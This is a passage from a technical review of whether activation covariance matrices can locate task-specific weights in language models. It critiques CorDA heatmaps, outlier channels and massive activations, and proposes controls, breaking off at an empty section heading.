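# Locating task-specific parts of language models from activation statistics

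## Activations, covariance and what it means to locate a task

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It uses the same weights for history questions, sums and computer code, and interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside such networks, have tried for years to find out which weights do what. One way is to disturb the network part by part and see what stops working. Another family of methods takes less computation. These methods run a small sample of a task through the model, record the vectors of numbers (activations) that arrive at each layer, summarize them in a statistic such as a covariance matrix, and use that statistic to select directions, weights or neurons. Engineers then train the selected parts, protect them from training, or delete them. This approach assumes that a description of a task's inputs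 also helps locate the parts of the model that perform the task. The assumption needs testing because the statistic describes what enters a layer, not what the model does with it.

### Linear layers and the residual stream

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers: stacks of similar blocks, each with an attention part and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Every token has one vector that passes from block to block, and this running vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write a block as two additions. If h is the stream on entry, then

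h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_out = h′ + MLP(h′)

Blocks add their outputs to the stream, so the stream at any depth equals the token's initial embedding plus the outputs of every earlier attention part and MLP. A pattern in a layer's input may therefore have originated many layers earlier.

Most of a block's weights are in linear layers, each of which multiplies an input vector x by a weight matrix W. Attention has four of these layers. The query, key and value projections turn each token's vector into three others. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much of the second token's value the first receives, and the output projection maps the collected values back to the width of the residual stream. The MLP processes each token separately. In the gated design used by Llama 3 and many other models, a gate projection and an up projection each expand the token's vector.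 The MLP applies a nonlinear function to the gate projection's result and multiplies it by the up projection's result, coordinate by coordinate. A down projection then maps the product back to the width of the stream. Each coordinate of a vector is called a channel, and an MLP neuron is one channel of the product.

Attention and the MLP each receive a normalised copy of the stream. In the common design that *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) describes, the query, key and value projections share one copy, and the gate and up projections share another, taken after attention. The seven linear layers of a block thus have only four different inputs. For this reason, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) use a single plot for query, key and value when they show activations of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B in *CorDA*, a fine-tuning method. Input statistics alone cannot separate the query projection's role in a task from the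 value projection's, because the two have identical statistics even though they do different work, and any difference between them has to come from the weights.

### The activation matrix and its covariance

Run a task sample through the model and stop at one linear layer. The activation matrix X has one row per channel and one column per token. In LLaMA-2-7B it has 4,096 rows at most layers and 11,008 at the down projection. With B prompts of L tokens each, it has N = B·L columns. Yang and colleagues summarise it as

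C = XXᵀ = x₁x₁ᵀ + x₂x₂ᵀ + … + x_N x_Nᵀ

where x_t is the column for token t. The entry of C in row i and column i is the sum of squares of channel i over all tokens, so the diagonal records how large each channel tends to be. The entry in row i and column j is the sum of products of channels i and j. It is large and positive when the two channels take big values of the same sign at the same tokens, large and negative when the signs are opposite, and near zero when the products cancel. For 4,096 channels that makes 16.8 million entries, however long the sample.

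C is a sum over tokens, so shuffling the tokens leaves it unchanged. It therefore does not record word order or which prompt a token came from. It also does not include the weights of the layer that receives X, or the model's answer.

For a direction v (a unit vector that defines a weighted combination of channels), vᵀCv equals the sum over tokens of (vᵀx_t)², the squared length of each activation along v. The first eigenvector of C is the direction that maximises this sum. The second maximises it among directions at right angles to the first, and so on. Each eigenvalue is the value of this sum for its eigenvector, and the eigenvalues add up to the sum of the squared entries of X.

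Although the literature calls C a covariance matrix, a statistician would object. A covariance measures how values vary around their mean, and C does not subtract the mean. Let m be the average of the columns and S the centred covariance, the average of (x_t − m)(x_t − m)ᵀ. Write each column as m plus a remainder. The remainders sum to zero, the cross terms vanish, and what is left is

C = N·S + N·mmᵀ

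Suppose a channel has mean 10 and standard deviation 1. Its diagonal entry in C is N·(1 + 100), and 99 per cent of that comes from the mean. If a second channel has the same mean and fluctuates independently of the first, their centred covariance is zero, but their off-diagonal entry in C is 100·N, which makes them look strongly related only because both means are far from zero.

Real activations can be close to this extreme. *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the mean vector with the leading eigenvector of C during the training of a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. Late in training, the cosine between the two approached 0.99 at the MLP input of layer 27, so they pointed in almost the same direction. In deep layers at that stage, the mean also accounted for about 95 per cent (median) of the square of the largest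 0.1 per cent of activations. These figures come from one small model and will differ in others. Where the mean dominates in this way, the top eigenvector of C is mostly an offset, and if unrelated text has the same offset, the eigenvector will be the same for every task.

The obvious remedy is to subtract a mean, but the choice of mean matters. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) models each activation as the sum of a bias shared by all text, a vector for the behaviour that the dataset displays, and noise. Under this model, averaging over the dataset removes the noise, so the dataset's mean is the bias plus the behaviour vector. Subtracting that mean removes both, while subtracting the mean of general text removes only the bias. The standard covariance calculation subtracts the task's own mean, so it can remove some of what distinguishes the task.

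A single token can also distort C. A token's contribution to C grows with the square of its vector's length, so one token of length 100 counts as much as 10,000 tokens of length 1. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) analyses the case where the first token, a marker that opens every input and is unrelated to the task, has a very large activation. It shows that the size of this activation alone is enough to dominate the leading eigenvalue, whatever the directions of the other tokens.

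Even after centring, activations vary much more along some directions than others. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) found that the top 50 directions held 47 per cent of the variance for toxic text and 40 per cent for safe text in mean-centred, 4,096-channel activations from a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. If the variance were spread evenly, 50 directions would hold 1.2 per cent. This concentration makes a short list of directions look like a reasonable summary of a task, although more than half of the variance lay outside the top 50.

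### A weight matrix as a sum of simple terms

Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any weight matrix into pieces that one can keep, drop or train one at a time:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ_R u_R v_Rᵀ

The v's are unit vectors in the input space, at right angles to one another, and the u's are the same in the output space. The singular values σ are positive and by convention run from largest to smallest. The number of terms, R, is the rank of W. Applied to an activation x, a term first computes vᵀx, a single number that measures how much of x lies along v. It then multiplies u by σ and by that number, and adds the result to the output. This is usually described as reading one direction and writing another. Each term has rank one because its output is always a multiple of u.

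A term with a large σ can contribute little to a given task. Take a layer with two channels that multiplies the first by 5 and the second by 1, so its singular values are 5 and 1. If a task's activations are all near (0.1, 10), the term with σ = 5 contributes about 0.5 to the output and the term with σ = 1 contributes about 10. The SVD of W alone ranks the two terms in the wrong order for this task because it doesn't depend on the inputs. Yang and colleagues instead decompose the product WC, a procedure they call context-oriented decomposition.

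### What a small sample leaves out

C is a sum of N rank-one terms of the form xxᵀ, one per token, so its rank cannot exceed the number of tokens. For a layer with 4,096 channels and a sample of 1,000 tokens, C has at most 1,000 eigenvalues above zero and gives exactly zero for at least 3,096 independent directions. Centring lowers the limit to 999 because the centred columns sum to zero. A zero eigenvalue means only that none of the 1,000 tokens had a component along that direction. Another 1,000 tokens from the same task might well have one.

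Repeated text further reduces the effective number of columns. In a model that processes text from left to right, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so a fixed instruction at the start of every prompt produces the same columns each time. Fifty prompts of 20 tokens make 1,000 columns. If the first 12 tokens are a shared instruction, only 12 + 50·8 = 412 columns are distinct, so the rank of C is at most 412.

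A matrix with zero eigenvalues has no inverse, and some methods need one. Yang and colleagues therefore add a small positive multiple of the diagonal's average to every diagonal entry of C. They then test how far C times its computed inverse is from the identity matrix, and double the multiple until the error falls below a threshold. The addition raises every eigenvalue by the same amount. In directions that the sample never reached, the eigenvalue therefore equals the added amount and carries no information about the task.

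Whether a sample is large enough depends on the number of distinct tokens, which papers report less often than the number of prompts. For one set of experiments, Yang and colleagues drew 256 segments of 256 tokens, or 65,536 tokens, which is ample for a layer of 4,096 channels. The same number of questions at twelve tokens each would give 3,072 tokens, which is too few. Having more tokens than channels does not guarantee that C is accurate. In a follow-up, *Dynamic Context-oriented Decomposition for Task-aware Low-rank Adaptation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that relying on a single random draw, usually of 256 items, makes the results vary, and they collect several candidate matrices for each layer and choose among them.

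### Dataset, task and capability

Papers in this area readily treat a set of prompts as "mathematics" or "world knowledge". *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey of how machine-learning researchers use data, adopts stricter terms from the computational linguist David Schlangen. A task consists of a space of inputs, a space of outputs and an expected mapping from one to the other. A dataset is a finite set of input–output pairs that exemplifies the task. *ECBD* (2024), a framework for designing benchmarks, treats a capability as a construct, such as a skill, that one often cannot observe or measure directly and has to infer from evidence. For example, the Natural Questions collection of search queries and answers is a dataset, answering short factual questions is a task, and recalling knowledge stored in the weights is a capability.

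Each of those steps can fail. *Targeting the Benchmark* (Schlangen, 2020) describes a well-known dataset of questions about pictures on which models did competitively without access to the pictures. They could therefore succeed on the dataset without the capability that had made the task interesting.

Activation statistics are computed from a dataset, so they reflect everything its prompts have in common, including the template, length, share of digits and language. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) show how much the wording can matter. They tested a model on the same 230 facts in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements, and tracked its answers through training. If the model used a shared store of facts, then once it could retrieve a fact in one format, it should have been able to retrieve that fact in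 any other format it had mastered. It could not do so in 47.9 per cent of the cases they could test. A sample of multiple-choice questions about capital cities may therefore be a poor guide to the weights that serve open questions about the same capitals.

Barez and colleagues report that one line of work on circuits (sub-networks that together produce a behaviour) defines a capability as a dataset of queries that exercise it. This definition makes success measurable but limits the finding to that dataset. An easy safeguard is to repeat the analysis on a second dataset for the same task, with different wording and layout.

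### Four claims and their tests

"This part of the model handles arithmetic" may mean that some statistic of the part's activations differs when the prompts contain arithmetic, or that the part is necessary for arithmetic, specific to it, or sufficient for it. Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support another.

To show that a statistic differs between two tasks, we compute it on samples of both. Samples of the same task also differ, because of chance and the choice of dataset, so the difference between tasks has to exceed the difference within each. This comparison requires no intervention on the model, and its result is only about the model's inputs. For example, the digits in arithmetic prompts would produce distinctive activations in the first layer even if the model could not add.

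A component is necessary if removing it damages the task. The test is ablation: set the component's activations to zero, run the task again and measure the loss. Removing anything does some harm, so the loss needs a baseline. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, remove a random set of parts of the same number and kind from elsewhere in the model, and define

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the component) / accuracy of the intact model

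However, zeroing a channel with a large mean removes a constant that later layers have always received, along with any information about the task. Replacing the activation with its mean avoids this problem. Li and Subramani ran their experiments with both methods and reached the same conclusions.

A component is specific to a task if removing it damages that task and leaves other tasks largely intact. Li and Subramani found circuits for six tasks in five models, using methods that estimate each part's effect on the answer from gradients or similar signals. When the parts were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, the circuits were necessary for most tasks, but removing a task's own circuit lowered performance on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did (5.4 with a second method of finding circuits). When the parts were single neurons, this difference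 was 29.4 points (26.8 with the second method). Heads and MLP blocks can thus be necessary for a task because most tasks depend on them.

Their gap differs slightly from specificity as defined here, because it compares the effects of removing different circuits on the same task. Suppose that removing circuit A ruins performance on every task and removing circuit B harms none. Task A then shows a wide gap, even though circuit A is not specific to it. Testing specificity also requires removing one circuit and comparing the effects across tasks, and the result applies only to the tasks tested.

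A component is sufficient if it can perform the task when most of the rest of the model is disabled. Barez and colleagues describe the usual test, which replaces all activations outside the component with those from a run on a corrupted prompt and checks whether the behaviour remains. Elhelo and colleagues use a milder version. They replace "France" in a question with placeholder tokens, then copy in the selected parts' activations from the original question. In one set of results, this restored between 69 and 102 per cent of the lost accuracy. The selected parts supplied the missing information, but the rest of the model was still processing the altered question and could contribute to the answer.

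A part of a model can be necessary for a task without being sufficient for it, or the reverse. An early layer that all text passes through is necessary for arithmetic but can't do arithmetic by itself. If a model has two routes to the same answer, either may be sufficient and neither necessary. Barez and colleagues note that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

Small sets of parts that pass all three kinds of test seem to exist. Elhelo and colleagues looked for attention heads and neurons that serve one fact in one format. Removing the ones they found cut accuracy on that fact and format by 29 to 89 per cent, and accuracy on other facts and other formats by at most 8 per cent. But they found these parts by training a selection mask directly against the criteria, using the model's answers on other facts and formats, which a covariance matrix does not contain.

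## Whether covariance and outlier channels differ between tasks

The evidence that covariance can distinguish tasks comes largely from a set of plots. Yang and colleagues ran three datasets through LLaMA-2-7B and plotted the covariance matrix C at several layers. MetaMath contains mathematics problems with worked solutions, while NQ Open and TriviaQA contain short factual questions. Yang and colleagues found that the plots for NQ Open and TriviaQA share some prominent patches, which they call outlier patterns, that are missing from the plots for MetaMath. They concluded that different tasks use different parts of the weights, and that C can therefore guide the choice of which parts to train or freeze.

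The plots may well show a real difference between the datasets, but it is less clear that the task causes it. Wording, length and layout also change C, and some of the largest activations in a language model are nearly the same for all text.

### The evidence from heatmaps

Each matrix has 16.8 million entries, too many to inspect by eye, so Yang and colleagues shrank it to a grid of 32 by 32 cells. Each cell stands for a block of 128 by 128 entries, or 344 by 344 at the down projection, whose input has 11,008 channels. They call this down-sampling and do not describe it further. A cell could show the average of its block, in which case positive and negative entries cancel, or a single entry, in which case the other 16,383 in a 128 by 128 block are left out. Either way, when the same cell stands out in two plots, both datasets have large values somewhere among the same 128 channels, but they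 may not share an outlier channel.

Yang and colleagues circled the matching patches in red and gave no similarity score. Even a score would have been weak evidence with so few datasets. Three datasets form only three pairs, so the two question-answering sets would be the most similar pair one time in three even if the task had no influence. The plots cover four inputs in the first block and the output projection's input in later blocks, but they all show the same three datasets, so they don't count as repetitions.

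The 2025 follow-up reprints the heatmaps and concludes more firmly that the weight channels that respond most differ between kinds of task. Yang and colleagues choose a matrix for each layer from a set of samples, by default five per task. These samples could also be used to measure how much C varies within a task, which is the baseline needed to interpret the heatmaps.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *KORE*, made the same kind of plot for LLaVA-1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model that takes pictures and text. They again reduced C to 32 by 32 cells at four inputs of the first block and circled the similar patches. POPE and HallusionBench, two tests of whether a model makes things up about a picture, shared patterns that MMBench, a broad test of visual skills, lacked.

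This confirmation is weaker than it looks. LLaVA-1.5's language model is derived from LLaMA-2, so the two sets of plots come from related models. POPE and HallusionBench consist of yes-or-no questions and MMBench of multiple-choice ones, so grouping these datasets by answer format gives the same groups as grouping them by supposed task. LLaVA-1.5 also turns each picture into 576 vectors, many more than the number of tokens in a typical question, so C mostly describes the pictures unless one leaves those columns out of X.

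An experiment that Yang and colleagues ran for another purpose provides better evidence. They used C to choose which components of the model's weights to discard, then measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The intact model scored 5.47 on WikiText-2, a collection of encyclopedia articles. After they discarded 1,024 components from every weight matrix, it scored 6.35 when C came from WikiText-2 and 8.69 when C came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text. When they tested on the Penn Treebank instead, the model scored 22.28 with C from the Penn Treebank and 29.69 with C from WikiText-2.

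Sample size mattered much less. Using 32 samples of WikiText-2 instead of 256 changed the score from 6.35 to 6.62. So covariance matrices from different datasets differ by more than sample size would explain, and the difference affects the model. But the task was the same in both cases: predicting the next token of English prose. Yang and colleagues take the result as a sign that C captures the context of a task, but it is at least as good evidence that C captures the kind of text.

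### How vocabulary and format enter the covariance

For one of the inputs in the heatmaps, the influence of vocabulary is a matter of arithmetic. The query, key and value projections in the first block of LLaMA-2-7B receive the normalised embedding of each token. No attention has taken place yet, and the model brings in word order only inside attention, so this vector depends on the identity of the token and on nothing else. If e_w is the normalised embedding of token w and n_w is the number of times that w occurs in the sample, then

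C = Σ_w n_w e_w e_wᵀ

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. At this layer C is a re-expression of a word count. "Subtract 3 from 8" and "Subtract 8 from 3" contain the same tokens and have different answers, and they give exactly the same C. A heatmap at this input shows that mathematics problems use different tokens from trivia questions, which we knew already.

The formula no longer holds for the other inputs in the first block, or for those in later blocks, because attention has already mixed the tokens. But the residual stream carries the token embeddings forward, so the influence of vocabulary should fade gradually. The heatmaps can't show how fast it fades, because the mathematics set differs from the other two in vocabulary at every depth.

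Prompt format affects the covariance because every token, including those in the template, adds a column to X. If every prompt has 60 tokens and 45 of them belong to a fixed template, three quarters of the columns describe the template. Two unrelated tasks that use this template will have similar covariances, and one task in two templates may look like two tasks. Yang and colleagues don't state which format they used for their heatmaps. When they use C, they compute it from questions alone for the question-answering sets and from problems with their solutions for the mathematics set. If they did the same for the heatmaps, MetaMath differs from the other two sets in length and in including answers, as well as in subject.

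Prompt length affects C in two ways. C is a sum over tokens, so its entries are roughly eight times as large for 256 problems of 100 tokens each as for 256 questions of 12 tokens each. Dividing by the number of tokens corrects for that, but the start of the prompt still makes up a larger share of a short prompt than of a long one. The first token, which has a very unusual activation vector in many models, is one of 12 tokens in each short question and one of 100 in each long problem.

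### Outlier channels in fine-tuned classifiers

Before CorDA, researchers had noticed that a few channels vary far more than the others and had asked what these channels are for. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) give the most detailed comparison across tasks in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, though their models are now small and old. They fine-tuned four encoders, which process a whole text at once (BERT, ALBERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa), and four models that process text from left to right (GPT-2 and versions of Pythia with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters).

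The five tasks were yes-or-no questions: whether a film review is positive, whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, whether one sentence follows from another, whether two sentences are paraphrases, and whether two questions are duplicates. Rudman and colleagues fine-tuned each model on each task with four random seeds, which makes 20 tuned copies per model. In each copy they took the sentence embedding, the single vector that represents the whole text, and counted a channel as an outlier if its variance was at least five times the average over all channels. This variance is computed after subtracting the mean, unlike the diagonal of C.

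The same channels were often outliers in different copies, and in GPT-2 and RoBERTa some were outliers in all 20. The three channels with the largest variance in GPT-2 were the same before and after fine-tuning. GPT-2 had only 8 different outlier channels across all 20 copies, fewer than would be likely if each of the five tasks had its own. BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa each had between 60 and 64, and DistilBERT had 24. DistilBERT is a smaller model trained to imitate BERT, and the four most common outlier channels were the same in both.

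The pattern was weaker in Pythia. No channel of the 70- or 160-million-parameter model was an outlier in more than 70 per cent of the copies. The size of the outliers also differed between models. The largest variance of any channel averaged 3,512 in GPT-2 and less than 10 in BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT, although all of these models had outliers by the same threshold of five times the average.

Rudman and colleagues next asked whether one such channel is enough to do the task. Using 500 training examples, they found the channel with the largest variance and computed its mean. They then tried 201 thresholds, from 50 below the mean to 50 above it in steps of 0.5, and kept the one that best separated the two answers. They classified each new text by which side of the threshold this channel's value fell on. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five tasks, and the loss as a share of the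 full accuracy.

| Model | Full representation (%) | One channel (%) | Average loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.90 | 79.66 | 2.85 |
| ALBERT | 85.38 | 80.13 | 6.12 |
| Pythia-160M | 80.06 | 74.71 | 7.48 |
| Pythia-410M | 84.69 | 75.02 | 11.44 |
| Pythia-70M | 76.23 | 65.84 | 12.58 |
| BERT | 83.58 | 69.43 | 16.33 |
| DistilBERT | 80.48 | 63.94 | 19.12 |
| RoBERTa | 88.17 | 71.21 | 19.23 |

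On film reviews, GPT-2 scored 91.69 per cent with one channel and 91.77 per cent with the whole vector. BERT lost much more on the task of matching questions to answers, falling from 90.11 per cent with the whole vector to 69.69 per cent with one channel. Because guessing gives about 50 per cent on a balanced task, this drop removed about half of BERT's advantage over guessing.

When Rudman and colleagues repeated the procedure for every channel in BERT, however, another outlier, the channel with the fifth-largest variance, lost only 0.56 per cent on that task. High variance was generally a good guide to which channels could do the task alone, but the channel with the highest variance was not always the right one.

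Part of this relationship between variance and accuracy is automatic. If the two answers are equally common and a channel's average is 2a higher for one than for the other, that separation adds a² to the channel's variance. Fine-tuning that widens the separation therefore raises the variance. This cannot explain why the same channels were already outliers in GPT-2 before it was fine-tuned on any of the five tasks.

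The experiments suggest that the task-specific knowledge in the paper's title is encoded in largely the same channels for each task. Fine-tuning produced a separate copy of the model for each task, so a high value in one channel may mean "positive" in the copy for film reviews and "paraphrase" in the copy for paraphrases. Rudman and colleagues themselves write that some models adapt "the same small set of outlier dimensions" to each task.

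They acknowledge that it is unclear why fine-tuning should favour these channels. One plausible reason is that the classifier multiplies each channel by a weight, so a small change to the weight of a high-variance channel changes the output more than the same change to the weight of a lower-variance one. High-variance channels would then be convenient for encoding the answer to any task.

A researcher who had only the film-review copy could easily mistake this channel for a sentiment channel, because its variance is huge, its value predicts the sentiment almost perfectly, and removing it would probably hurt performance on the task. With only the paraphrase copy, the same researcher would find the same channel and call it a paraphrase channel. Being able to read an answer from a channel also doesn't show that the channel computes the answer, since every earlier layer has contributed to its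 value.

In a model that hasn't been fine-tuned for one task, each outlier channel must work for all text. Rudman and colleagues cite earlier studies that trace outlier channels to token frequency, with common tokens reaching much larger values in these channels than rare ones. If so, two datasets could have the same outlier channels but differ in the size of the values there, simply because one uses rarer words.

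### Massive activations

Larger left-to-right models have more extreme outliers. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call an activation massive if its size exceeds 100 and is about 1,000 times the median size in the same vector. In the residual stream of LLaMA-2-7B, they found massive activations in two channels, and only at the first token of the input and the first full stop or line break. These activations appear after the first few blocks and last until near the end of the network.

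Massive activations hardly change from one text to another. When Sun and colleagues set them to zero, the model's predictions collapsed, but when they replaced each one with its average over other texts, the model worked as well as before. The activations therefore act as constants that the model needs for everything it does, including arithmetic, and they carry almost no information about the prompt.

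Their main role seems to involve attention. A head's attention weights over the available tokens add up to one, even when none of those tokens holds useful information for the head. In many heads, most of the attention goes to the first token, whatever that token is. This is called an attention sink. Sun and colleagues found that attention concentrates on the tokens with massive activations.

A single such value can dominate a covariance matrix. In a matrix of 100 tokens by 4,096 channels where every entry has size 1, changing one entry to 1,000 brings the sum of the squared entries to about 1.41 million. This sum equals the sum of the eigenvalues of C, and the large entry accounts for 71 per cent of it. The leading eigenvector points almost exactly along that entry's channel. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* derives this effect in general form.

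That calculation applies to the residual stream. The effect is smaller in most linear layers, which receive a normalised copy of the stream. In LLaMA-2-7B, normalisation gives every token's vector the same length before a learned scaling of each channel, so the first token then counts for no more than any other. But the first token is the same marker in every prompt and has nothing before it, so its vector is always identical and all its contributions to C fall along one direction. Ignoring the learned scaling, this direction holds at least 8.3 per cent (one twelfth) of the total when prompts are 12 tokens long, and at least 1 per cent when they are 100 tokens long. An average direction among the 4,096 holds 0.024 per cent. A task with short questions and a task with long problems would therefore differ visibly along the first token's direction even if everything after that token were comparable.

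The inputs to the attention output projection and the down projection are not normalised in this design, so a single token with a very large vector can dominate C there. Yang and colleagues' heatmaps for later blocks could be affected, because they all come from the input of the output projection. Massive activations have not yet appeared in the first block, so token counts are the more likely explanation for the heatmaps there.

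In the follow-up, Yang and colleagues observe that the product WC in the first block has several extremely large singular values, and they suggest that activation outliers cause them. If these outliers occur in most text, the components with the largest singular values will be common to most tasks. The decomposition's usefulness for a particular task would then depend on components with smaller singular values.

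### Comparing whole covariance matrices

A similarity score could replace the red circles, but shared outliers can distort the score too. Chang and Bergen (2025) faced this problem in *Bigram Subnetworks* when they compared covariances between the layers of a model. They were studying small subsets of a model's parameters that predict each token from the one before it, and wanted to know whether such a subset reproduces how activations change from layer to layer in the full model.

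For two matrices A and B, their measure is

similarity = Σ A_ij B_ij / √(Σ A_ij² · Σ B_ij²)

which treats each matrix as one long vector and takes the cosine of the angle between the two. A score of 1 means that the matrices are the same up to scale. For covariance matrices, 0 means that they have no direction in common. Before computing it, Chang and Bergen removed the top direction from the activations, following earlier work, because this direction is often an outlier that dominates the covariance.

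An example shows how much that step can change the similarity. Suppose two tasks share one direction with eigenvalue 100, and each also has 50 directions with eigenvalue 1 that don't overlap with the other task's. The numerator is 100² = 10,000 and the denominator is 10,000 + 50, so the similarity is 0.995. Without the shared direction, the similarity is 0. The tasks have only an offset in common, but a researcher relying on the raw score would conclude that covariance does not vary with the task.

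So shared outliers can hide a difference between tasks, just as vocabulary and format can create one. The heatmaps face both problems at once.

Chang and Bergen's results also show that a high similarity must be compared with a baseline before it can count as evidence of shared processing. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the initial embeddings had a low similarity to all later layers, and the later layers formed groups with similar covariances. A subnetwork with 0.17 per cent of the parameters (not counting embeddings) reproduced much of this pattern. A random subnetwork of the same size gave similarities close to 1.0 between all layers, because it had so few parameters that the activations passed through nearly unchanged.

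They compare layers, not tasks. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) covers many tasks, using 14 models and 12 benchmarks with prompts that ask the model to choose among given answers. For each prompt and layer, Eliasof subtracts the average token vector and computes the covariance between tokens, so the matrix has one row and one column per token instead of per channel.

This matrix is closely related to C. For any matrix M, the products MMᵀ and MᵀM have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so those of Eliasof's matrix match those of the centred channel covariance for the same prompt, up to a constant factor. The two matrices therefore have the same effective rank, a measure of how many directions share the variance. The effective rank is 10 when there are ten equal nonzero eigenvalues, and close to 1 when one eigenvalue is much larger than all the others combined.

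In 99.97 per cent of 19,880 combinations of prompt and model, the effective rank was lowest at an intermediate layer. It typically fell in the early layers and rose towards the end. Eliasof then gave three models the same question and options, changing only whether the instruction was to select an answer or merely to inspect them. The range of layers with low rank was almost the same for both instructions, with an overlap of 0.996 out of 1, and the layer with the lowest rank was the same. When placeholders of about the same length replaced the answer options, the overlap was still 0.947, although relations between the options were weaker in the later layers.

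These tasks thus share a profile of compression followed by expansion, but they may not share the same directions. Two prompts can have identical eigenvalues and entirely different eigenvectors, and the methods that locate components depend on the eigenvectors.

Massive activations offer a simple explanation for the compression. In any layer where the first token has an enormous vector, it pushes the effective rank towards 1, whatever the prompt. Eliasof also computed a version that scales every token to the same length, and the minimum inside the network still appeared in 91.3 per cent of cases. This doesn't rule out the first token as the cause, because the tokens are scaled only after the average is subtracted. If the first token has length 2,000 and the prompt has 100 tokens, the first token shifts the average by 20 along its own direction, and subtracting the average moves every other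 token by 20 the opposite way. Where ordinary tokens are shorter than that, they all end up pointing roughly the same way, and rescaling does not undo it. Deleting the first token before computing the average would show whether it causes the compression.

Eliasof measured the influence of surface features. These were prompt length, number of characters, tokens per character, the number and length of the answer options, and the average size of the activations. Together they explained 62 per cent of the variation in how far the rank rose again after its minimum, but only 5 per cent of the variation in where in the network the minimum lay. The size of an effect in a covariance matrix can therefore depend heavily on the form of the prompt even when the effect's position in the network does not.

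Eliasof also tried to predict a task's family from four summary numbers, testing on models the classifier had not seen in training. The covariance features scored 0.245, where 1 is perfect, and the version with tokens of equal length scored 0.393. These low scores suggest that the general shape of the spectrum is of little use for recognising a task. They do not rule out a clear difference between tasks in the directions themselves, because four numbers capture only a small part of what a covariance matrix contains.

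### What a proper test would compare

C follows the task only if datasets of the same task have more similar covariances than datasets of different tasks, by more than chance would explain. The test must count datasets rather than prompts, because even a thousand prompts from one source share features specific to that source. Two tasks with four datasets each give 12 pairs within a task and 16 between tasks to compare. There are 35 ways to divide the eight datasets into two groups of four. If dividing them by task gives a larger gap in similarity than the other 34 divisions, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 35, or about 3 per cent. With only three datasets, the lowest possible probability is 1 in 3.

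Each dataset should appear in at least two templates, with the same number of tokens and prompts of similar length, to separate the effect of the task from that of the format. If C depends mainly on the task, it should be more similar between two sets of arithmetic problems in different templates than between arithmetic and history questions in the same template. The opposite result would mean that C mostly reflects the format.

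Before computing C, we would delete the columns for the first token, any other token with a massive activation, and the fixed template. We would then subtract the mean of general text, which preserves the difference between that mean and the task's own. For the remaining shared outliers, we would find the dominant directions in unrelated text and remove those same directions from every dataset. This is safer than removing each dataset's top direction separately, as Chang and Bergen did for their layers, because that could discard task information if the top direction differs between tasks. Our approach may still remove some useful information, since Rudman and colleagues found that a large shared channel can hold an answer. We would therefore report the scores for every layer with and without this step.

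Vocabulary needs a separate control. One option is to scramble the tokens within each prompt and recompute C on the scrambled prompts. Scrambling doesn't change C at the first block's query, key and value input. In later layers, if C differs as much between scrambled arithmetic and scrambled history prompts as between the intact ones, the words alone account for the difference. However, scrambled text is unusual input and may produce unusual activations.

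Building the tasks from the same words would give a cleaner comparison. Eliasof did this on a small scale with statements such as "Alice is left of Bob", changing "left" to "right" so that the correct answer changed but the number of tokens did not. In 30 cases with one model and 20 with another, this altered the relations between context and options in late layers more than changing names did, and the layer of lowest rank stayed the same. The measure depends on which option is correct, so part of the change reflects the new answer key. For arithmetic, one could ask for the sum of two numbers in half of the prompts and for the larger of the same two numbers in the other half. The digits, length and template would then match almost exactly, and a difference in C after the instruction would have to come from what the model does with the numbers or from the wording of the instruction.

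## Decomposing a weight matrix along a task's activations

A covariance matrix cannot select weights by itself, even if it is distinctive of a task. CorDA applies SVD to WC, the product of the weight matrix and the covariance matrix, to get a ranked list of rank-one components that add up to W. Yang and colleagues expect the top components to capture the ability that the task sample exercises. The ranking depends on the sample, but a component can also rank high because its direction is large in all text or because the method gives large directions extra weight, and neither reason has much to do with the task.

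### From the covariance to a ranked list

For one linear layer, the procedure is short. Pass the task sample through the model, collect C = XXᵀ, and decompose

WC = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ_R u_R v_Rᵀ

The model never uses WC, so the last step is to multiply both sides by the inverse of C, which gives back the weights:

W = σ₁u₁(v₁ᵀC⁻¹) + σ₂u₂(v₂ᵀC⁻¹) + … + σ_R u_R(v_RᵀC⁻¹)

The output directions u are still unit vectors at right angles to one another, but the vectors C⁻¹v that multiply the input generally are not, because C⁻¹ changes the lengths of the vectors v and the angles between them. With all R components in place, the layer computes what it did before, apart from rounding error. The sample matters only when someone drops, freezes or trains some of the components.

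Because the u's are at right angles, the squared outputs of the components simply add up. Over the whole sample, component i contributes

σᵢ² · vᵢᵀC⁻¹vᵢ

to the total. The list is in order of σᵢ alone, and the second factor can reverse that order. It is small when vᵢ lies along a direction of large activations, since C⁻¹ is small there. A component with a huge σᵢ may therefore add less to the layer's output than one much further down.

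When C has no inverse, Yang and colleagues add a value λ to its diagonal, increasing λ until a numerical check succeeds. They then decompose W(C + λI) = WC + λW, where I is the identity matrix. For an input direction that the sample never reached, WC is zero, so the result depends only on λW. As λ grows, the decomposition approaches the plain SVD of W. A small sample therefore produces a decomposition that depends partly on the task and partly on the weights alone, and we cannot tell from the singular values which parts are which.

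### The weighting that loses the least

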